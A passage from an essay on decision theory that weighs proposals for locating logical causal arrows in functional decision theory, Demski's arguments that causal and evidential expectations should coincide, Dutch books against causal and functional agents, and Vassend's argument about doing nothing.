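In a footnote, they add that they use graphs only for the independence relations that the graphs encode. In their example, the act in a causal agent's graph of Newcomb's problem is *causally* independent of the forecast, though the two are strongly correlated. She cannot infer this independence directly from her probabilities for the act and the forecast, so they are not conceding that probabilities are enough.

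### Three ways to find the arrows

*operationalizing fdt*, Hebbar's 2026 post, tries to fill the gap. Hebbar thinks that some logical facts cause others. One of his examples is that a positive power of 3 and a positive power of 5 are 2 apart in exactly two cases: 3 and 5, and 27 and 25. It is natural to explain this by simpler facts, such as 25 + 2 = 27, but odd to do the reverse. He suspects that the concept of causality matters because we can use causal graphs to work out which variables are independent once we know others, and that the same rules can define causation between logical facts.

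Hebbar's simplest proposal is to start from the agent's world model. She has to act before she has worked everything out, so she needs joint probabilities for logical facts anyway. She can check which facts are independent given which others, and draw the graph that fits. But this works only for facts she is unsure about. A statement with a probability of 1 is independent of every other statement, so an agent who knew every logical fact would draw a graph with no arrows. She therefore needs some way to forget what she knows, or to return to an earlier state of mind. Hebbar has no specific method for this, though he thinks makeshift ones might work in practice.

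A logical inductor, the market-like algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements, would make the rewinding more precise. It revises its probabilities step by step, so the agent could use those from a step at which the relevant facts were still uncertain. If she goes back too far, the probabilities may not yet reflect that the predictor's program contains a copy of hers, and F will look independent of the forecast. If she does not go back far enough, they may already reflect what F is. Different steps could also give different graphs, and Hebbar does not offer a rule for choosing between them.

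Hebbar's remaining proposal would let the agent draw the graph even if she already knew every fact in it. Two facts count as dependent if their shortest proofs share structure, so that proving both together takes less work than proving each separately. For example, a proof of what the predictor's simulation returns could reuse most of a proof of what the agent's algorithm returns. Since people become confident of many things without proof, Hebbar would extend the idea from proofs to heuristic arguments.

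One reader objected that this measure cannot capture negative dependence, because having a proof of one fact never makes another harder to prove. A second problem is that shared structure is symmetrical, so it can show that two facts are connected but not which depends on which. A third is that only true statements have sound proofs. If the algorithm in fact returns "both", no sound proof concludes that it returns "one box", so the agent cannot work out what the forecast would be in that case by comparing proofs, and she still needs probabilities.

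In practice, Hebbar would guess the causal structure intuitively, check the guess against the conditional dependencies, and revise it until the two match. He accepts that a proper formalisation would eliminate the guess. Until one exists, any arrow that the dependencies leave undetermined comes from intuition.

### Quirks as a test of direction

Hebbar concedes that several causal graphs can fit the same probabilities but imply different effects of interventions, and he calls this the biggest obstacle to his view. He replies that real causal graphs contain a great many variables, so if one thing does not cause another, we can probably find a pattern of dependence that proves it.

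We can test this reply on the two cases where the direction of the arrows matters most. Suppose the agent's program rounds numbers in an unusual way that makes its output, F, more likely to be "cooperate". If F influences the other player's output, G, then learning about this quirk should change her probability for G. If G influences F instead, or a common cause links them, learning about it should not change that probability.

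When the other player is an inexact twin, who approximates the same theory in a different way, the agent's rounding rule is no evidence about what he will do, so F is not upstream of G. In Newcomb's problem, the rounding rule is evidence about the forecast, because the predictor has modelled her whole program, including that rule. Once she knows F, the rule gives her no further information about the forecast, as we would expect if F influences the forecast. If F and the forecast instead shared a hidden common cause, some connection between the rule and the forecast would remain.

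So an agent can sometimes recover the arrows from probabilities if she considers enough variables. The test needs at least one arrow to start with, from the quirk to F, and it assumes that different influences do not happen to cancel out. But it gives FDT's usual verdict in Newcomb's problem and supports Kollin's conclusion that functional agents defect against inexact twins.

### Can the graph overrule the probabilities it came from?

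A graph derived entirely from the agent's probabilities can change the verdict by determining which weights the agent uses. Output-EDT does not use all of the agent's probabilities. It weights each possible state z of F's direct causes by P(z | F=a), while FDT weights it by P(z), and both weights come from the same distribution.

On this view, logical causation is a reason to ignore some correlations, not a new fact about the world. A causal theorist can defend ignoring the link between a barometer and a storm by pointing out that the link breaks when someone moves the mercury by hand. A functional theorist cannot demonstrate this for a link between two mathematical facts. She can say only that her output does not explain the other fact, and an evidential theorist can reply that her output is still excellent evidence for it.

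Hebbar asks why anyone should bother with logical causation instead of a highly updateless EDT, and answers that a decision theory should give the right verdict for the right reason. But he is very uncertain whether his own intuitions are evidential or causal. One reader noticed that he asks for the right reasons but then compares the theories by whether he likes their verdicts.

Troll Bridge raises a further problem besides the weights. Once the agent has proved that the bridge will blow up if she crosses, she gives probability zero to the case where she crosses and arithmetic is consistent. The expected value of crossing in that case is then undefined, so no choice of weights can give FDT's answer. The functional theorist's figure of 10 for a safe crossing must come from somewhere else, such as a rule in the theorist's model for how the troll behaves. Here the graph and its rules do contain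 something that the agent's current probabilities lack.

Rewinding could supply the missing figure. Before she found the proof, she may have thought that arithmetic had a 1% chance of being inconsistent and that crossing was no evidence of this. Then crossing is worth 9.8 under both output-EDT and FDT, so an evidential agent who rewinds will also cross. In this case, Hebbar's method gives the same verdict as FDT because it makes the agent forget the proof, and cutting arrows doesn't change that verdict.

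### Demski's case for equal expectations

Demski argued for several years that causal and evidential expectations should coincide. He used "causal" to mean any method of working out what would happen if an agent took a given action, including methods that use logical causation, so his argument applies to FDT as well as to CDT.

*Mixed Strategy Ratifiability Implies CDT=EDT* gives a graphical version of the argument. The agent chooses a mixed strategy, which assigns a probability to each act, and knows which strategy she has chosen. If nothing else influences her act, then given her strategy, the act is like the roll of a die and correlates only with what it causes. Conditioning on the act therefore gives the same result as intervening on it. This is a special case of the rule that conditioning and intervening agree when no back-door path is open.

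To use the argument for FDT, we would have to suppose that the agent knows every mathematical fact upstream of her output but does not yet know the output. This is a strange state of mind, because an agent who knew what the ideal theory recommends would usually have a good idea of what her own approximation of it will return. If she were in this state, FDT and output-EDT would no longer differ, because her output would no longer be evidence about anything upstream of it.

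Demski also argues from learning in *A Rationality Condition for CDT Is That It Equal EDT (Part 2)* (2018). He starts from the principle that a true supposition should lead only to true conclusions. An agent who keeps choosing an option should therefore come to expect what actually happens when she chooses it. Her expectations are flawed if they keep differing from the results in a way she could easily correct.

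He illustrates this with an unfair game of matching pennies, in which the opponent sees the agent's move before replying. The agent always gets 0, but her other move would have won 1 if the opponent's reply had stayed the same. A causal agent holds the reply fixed, so she comes to value each move at ½, although she never wins. She would stay in the game even if she could leave and collect ¼. (Demski's text says the evidential agent stays, which must be a slip.) An evidential agent expects 0 from playing and leaves. So does a functional agent, because the opponent's reply is downstream of her output.

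The principle does not constrain expectations about options that the agent never takes. A committed two-boxer in Newcomb's problem expects $11,000 from taking both boxes whether she conditions or intervenes, and her average winnings match. For one-boxing, she would expect $990,000 if she conditions and $10,000 if she intervenes, but she never one-boxes, so she never finds out which is right. Demski calls this a major caveat, since agents whose expectations agree about every action they actually take may still act differently.

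### A bookmaker and a causal agent

Experience cannot correct such an agent, but a bookmaker may be able to exploit her. A Dutch book is a set of bets that someone accepts one by one, although together they guarantee her a loss. In *Dutch-Booking CDT*, Demski constructs one from the Death in Damascus problem. An agent must choose between two cities, and Death waits in the one where he has predicted she will be. His predictions are perfect, so she is certain to die. But a causal agent who is equally likely to choose either city treats Death's location as fixed, and gives herself a 50% chance of survival.

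The bookmaker lets her combine her choice of city with a bet in which she gives up 1 unit of utility and gets back 3 if she lives. By her causal calculation, the bet is worth 0.5 × 3 − 1 = 0.5, so she accepts. Once she has chosen a city, she no longer imagines changing her location and knows that Death will be there. The bookmaker then offers her half a unit if she agrees to give up 3 should she live. She accepts because she is certain that she will die. The 3-unit payoffs cancel out, and she has lost half a unit.

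Foreseeing this does not help her, because the bookmaker makes the second offer whether or not she takes the first bet, so the first bet still looks profitable. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) make a related argument in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*. In one of their scenarios, a causal agent loses money on average through a single choice. Another extends this to a Dutch book over time.

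A functional agent refuses the bet about Death. Death's prediction depends on her algorithm's output, so she expects to die whichever city it selects. Her expectations here match an evidential agent's, so no one can use the bet to exploit her.

The functional agent also escapes a version that Demski built from the cosmic ray. A reader had objected that a large enough bet would change which option was best, and so what the choice was evidence of, so Demski used tiny bets. An agent nearly always takes the left path, and if she goes right, a one-in-a-million cosmic ray has probably hit her. Before deciding, she pays a millionth of a unit for a bet that returns 2 if she goes right and a ray has hit her. While she is deciding, the bookmaker offers her a tenth of a millionth to take the opposite side. A causal agent who sets her act to "left" thinks she cannot lose this second bet, so she accepts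 and ends up losing nine tenths of a millionth overall. A functional agent who sets her output to "left" allows that a ray could still send her right. She declines because the second bet would cost her two millionths on average.

### Taking the bets to FDT

To exploit a functional agent, the bookmaker needs a case where intervening on F and conditioning on F give different expectations. The game between inexact twins is one such case. Beforehand, the agent thinks she is equally likely to cooperate or defect. She gives the other player an 82% chance of cooperating if she conditions on cooperating, but only a 50% chance if she sets F to "cooperate".

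Demski later revised his argument so that the agent first bets according to her ordinary probabilities, then bets again while she is deciding. We can apply the same method here with a bet that is void unless she cooperates. If she does, she wins $1,000 when the other player cooperates and loses $1,000 when he defects.

1. Before she deliberates, the bookmaker sells her this bet for $20. By her own probabilities it is worth 0.5 × (0.82 × $1,000 − 0.18 × $1,000) = $320, so she buys it.
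2. While she is choosing between cooperating and defecting, the bookmaker offers her $10 to take the opposite side of the same bet. If she sets F to "cooperate", she thinks that the other player is equally likely to do either, so the opposite side is worth nothing and the $10 is pure profit. If she sets F to "defect", the bet is void and she also keeps the $10. She accepts in both cases.
3. The two bets cancel out whatever happens. She has paid $20 and received $10.

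An agent who follows output-EDT does not lose this way. If she is going to cooperate, she expects the opposite side to cost her $640 on average, so she does not take it for $10.

In general, let c be the expected utility of an output under intervention and e its expected utility under conditioning. If e is larger, the bookmaker sells a bet that pays V − c if the agent returns that output and is void otherwise. If c is larger, the bet pays c − V instead. Either way, before the decision the bet is worth |e − c| times the probability of the output, but during the decision it seems to be worth nothing.

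The argument requires that the agent might return the output in question. If she is certain to defect, she will pay nothing for a bet that is void when she defects. If she thinks there is one chance in a thousand that she will cooperate, the first bet is worth only 64 cents to her. Demski accepts that larger gaps between the two expectations are more tolerable for less likely options.

The Dutch book also requires that she learn nothing relevant between the two bets. If she works out in the meantime that the ideal theory recommends defecting, then the other player has a 10% chance of cooperating whatever she does, and conditioning and intervening give the same probability. The Dutch book is harder to carry out against a functional agent than against a causal one, because the correlation exists only while she is unsure what her theory recommends, and deliberation tends to remove that uncertainty.

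Buying the bet must not change how likely she is to cooperate or how closely the two outputs match. Demski defends this requirement by noting that a bookmaker can keep the stakes very small, and that Dutch book arguments always assume bets don't change the underlying probabilities.

The most important assumption for FDT is that when she buys the first bet, she predicts her later output instead of choosing it. This is right if she sets one output at a time. But in the policy version of FDT, which Yudkowsky and Soares prefer, she would compare plans such as "buy the bet and cooperate" and "refuse the bet and defect". The other player has a 50% chance of cooperating under every plan when the intervention is on her policy, so the first bet never seems to be worth $20. She refuses it and cannot be exploited. The Dutch book therefore counts against the formula in the FDT paper but not against the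 policy version.

Even against the published formula, the argument shows only that the two expectations should match for any output the agent might return, not that output-EDT is the correct theory. A functional theorist could make them match by redrawing her graph so that inexact twins influence each other. She would then cooperate, but she would have chosen her arrows to fit the conditional probabilities.

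### What Demski withdrew

In *CDT=EDT=UDT* (January 2019), Demski gave up the view that this equality settles how counterfactuals work. One reason was a transparent Newcomb problem with a perfect predictor. An agent who repeatedly faces this problem sees a full box only when she will take just that box. She never learns what happens if she sees a full box and takes both, so her expectation about it could be anything. Demski shows that a learning agent based on logical induction might settle on either choice, depending on its initial beliefs.

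Demski also came to doubt that his Dutch book supports EDT. It penalises an agent for valuing a bet differently at two times, but EDT also leads to inconsistency over time. An evidential agent would pay in advance to stop herself from answering the termite letter as she otherwise would. Demski saw no good reason to penalise only the kind of inconsistency that CDT has and EDT lacks. If consistency over time is what matters, the argument favours an updateless theory over both.

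The graph argument had a different weakness in that it treated whatever the agent observes as certain, so she could not wonder whether she was a simulation inside the predictor. Demski argued for using Jessica Taylor's framework instead, which allows for this doubt. With suitable rules for reasoning about their own position, causal and evidential agents would both behave much like updateless ones. He later withdrew his support for this direction too, in a note added to the post, although he still endorses most of the post's observations. He kept the narrower claim about bets, and in October 2020 he published a revised Dutch book, which he presented as a constraint on theories of counterfactuals rather than a case for EDT.

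The same post suggests a way to learn logical dependence. The agent can run her own algorithm on the input "full box" even when the box is empty, and see what it returns. Over many rounds, she would notice that the box is empty whenever her algorithm would have returned "both". This tells her what correlates with each output, which is the kind of data output-EDT uses. To learn that the output *influences* the box, she would still need something like the test with quirks.

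### Doing nothing

Vassend (2022), however, argues in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing* that evidential theorists cannot always imitate causal reasoning, even if they condition on every common cause. In his example, a woman's computer usually works but sometimes freezes. She does not know how to repair it, so she should leave it alone. Vassend thinks she reaches this conclusion by reasoning that leaving the computer alone will not change how likely it is to work, and that tampering with it will make it less likely to work.

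He proves that the two claims cannot both be true if we express them as conditional probabilities. The overall chance that the computer works is an average of its chances under each option, weighted by how likely she is to choose that option. If one option left the chance equal to this average and every other option lowered it, the average would have to be lower than itself. The proof assumes that tampering is possible. It doesn't require her to have probabilities for her own acts, only that her other beliefs are consistent with some such probabilities.

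His formal example is a machine that works when two parts, U and X, are in the same state. Suppose each state of U is equally likely and X normally matches U 90% of the time. If the agent forces X into either state, the machine has a 50% chance of working. If she does nothing, Pearl's framework leaves the graph and the probabilities unchanged, so the chance is 90%.

Suppose an evidential agent starts out assigning a 90% chance to the machine working. She thinks there is a 10% chance that she will force X into one state, a 10% chance that she will force it into the other, and an 80% chance that she will leave it alone. If the machine has an average chance of 50% of working when she forces X, she must believe that it is certain to work when she leaves X alone, since 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 100% = 90%. This belief is a problem for her, and the usual evidential remedy does not help because there is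 no common cause to condition on.

She can reply that 90% is the chance of success *given* that she leaves the machine alone, not the overall chance, because it is how often the machine has worked when nobody interfered. The overall chance is then 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 90% = 82%. Vassend objects that her opinion of the machine now depends on what she expects to do, and that she cannot just match it to the past record. This seems a minor drawback, because she still applies the record to the situation it came from. She also makes the right decision, which is to leave the machine alone.

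The argument does not carry over to FDT. Vassend points out that in Newcomb-like problems every option changes the graph in the same way, whereas in his cases one option leaves the graph unchanged. An FDT agent has no such option, because her algorithm has to return something, and returning "leave it alone" intervenes on F just as much as returning "interfere" does.

FDT shares the supposed defect of output-EDT. Vassend's causal theorist keeps her acts outside the graph and treats them as operations she can perform on it. Yudkowsky and Soares put F inside the graph and give its values probabilities. If nothing upstream of F influences the machine, the overall chance of success is again an average over the agent's possible outputs, and an FDT agent also calculates 82%. If this is a reason to reject output-EDT, it is equally a reason to reject FDT as published.

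One of Vassend's replies to his critics does apply to logical facts. Some critics told him that evidential theorists may use any conditional probabilities, however they arrived at them. He answers that this would make the dispute empty, because anyone could copy the results of a causal calculation into a table and call them conditional probabilities. An evidential theorist could match FDT's choice against an inexact twin in the same way, by declaring the two outputs independent. But she believes the outputs match 82% of the time, and if she keeps that belief, she should cooperate according to output-EDT.
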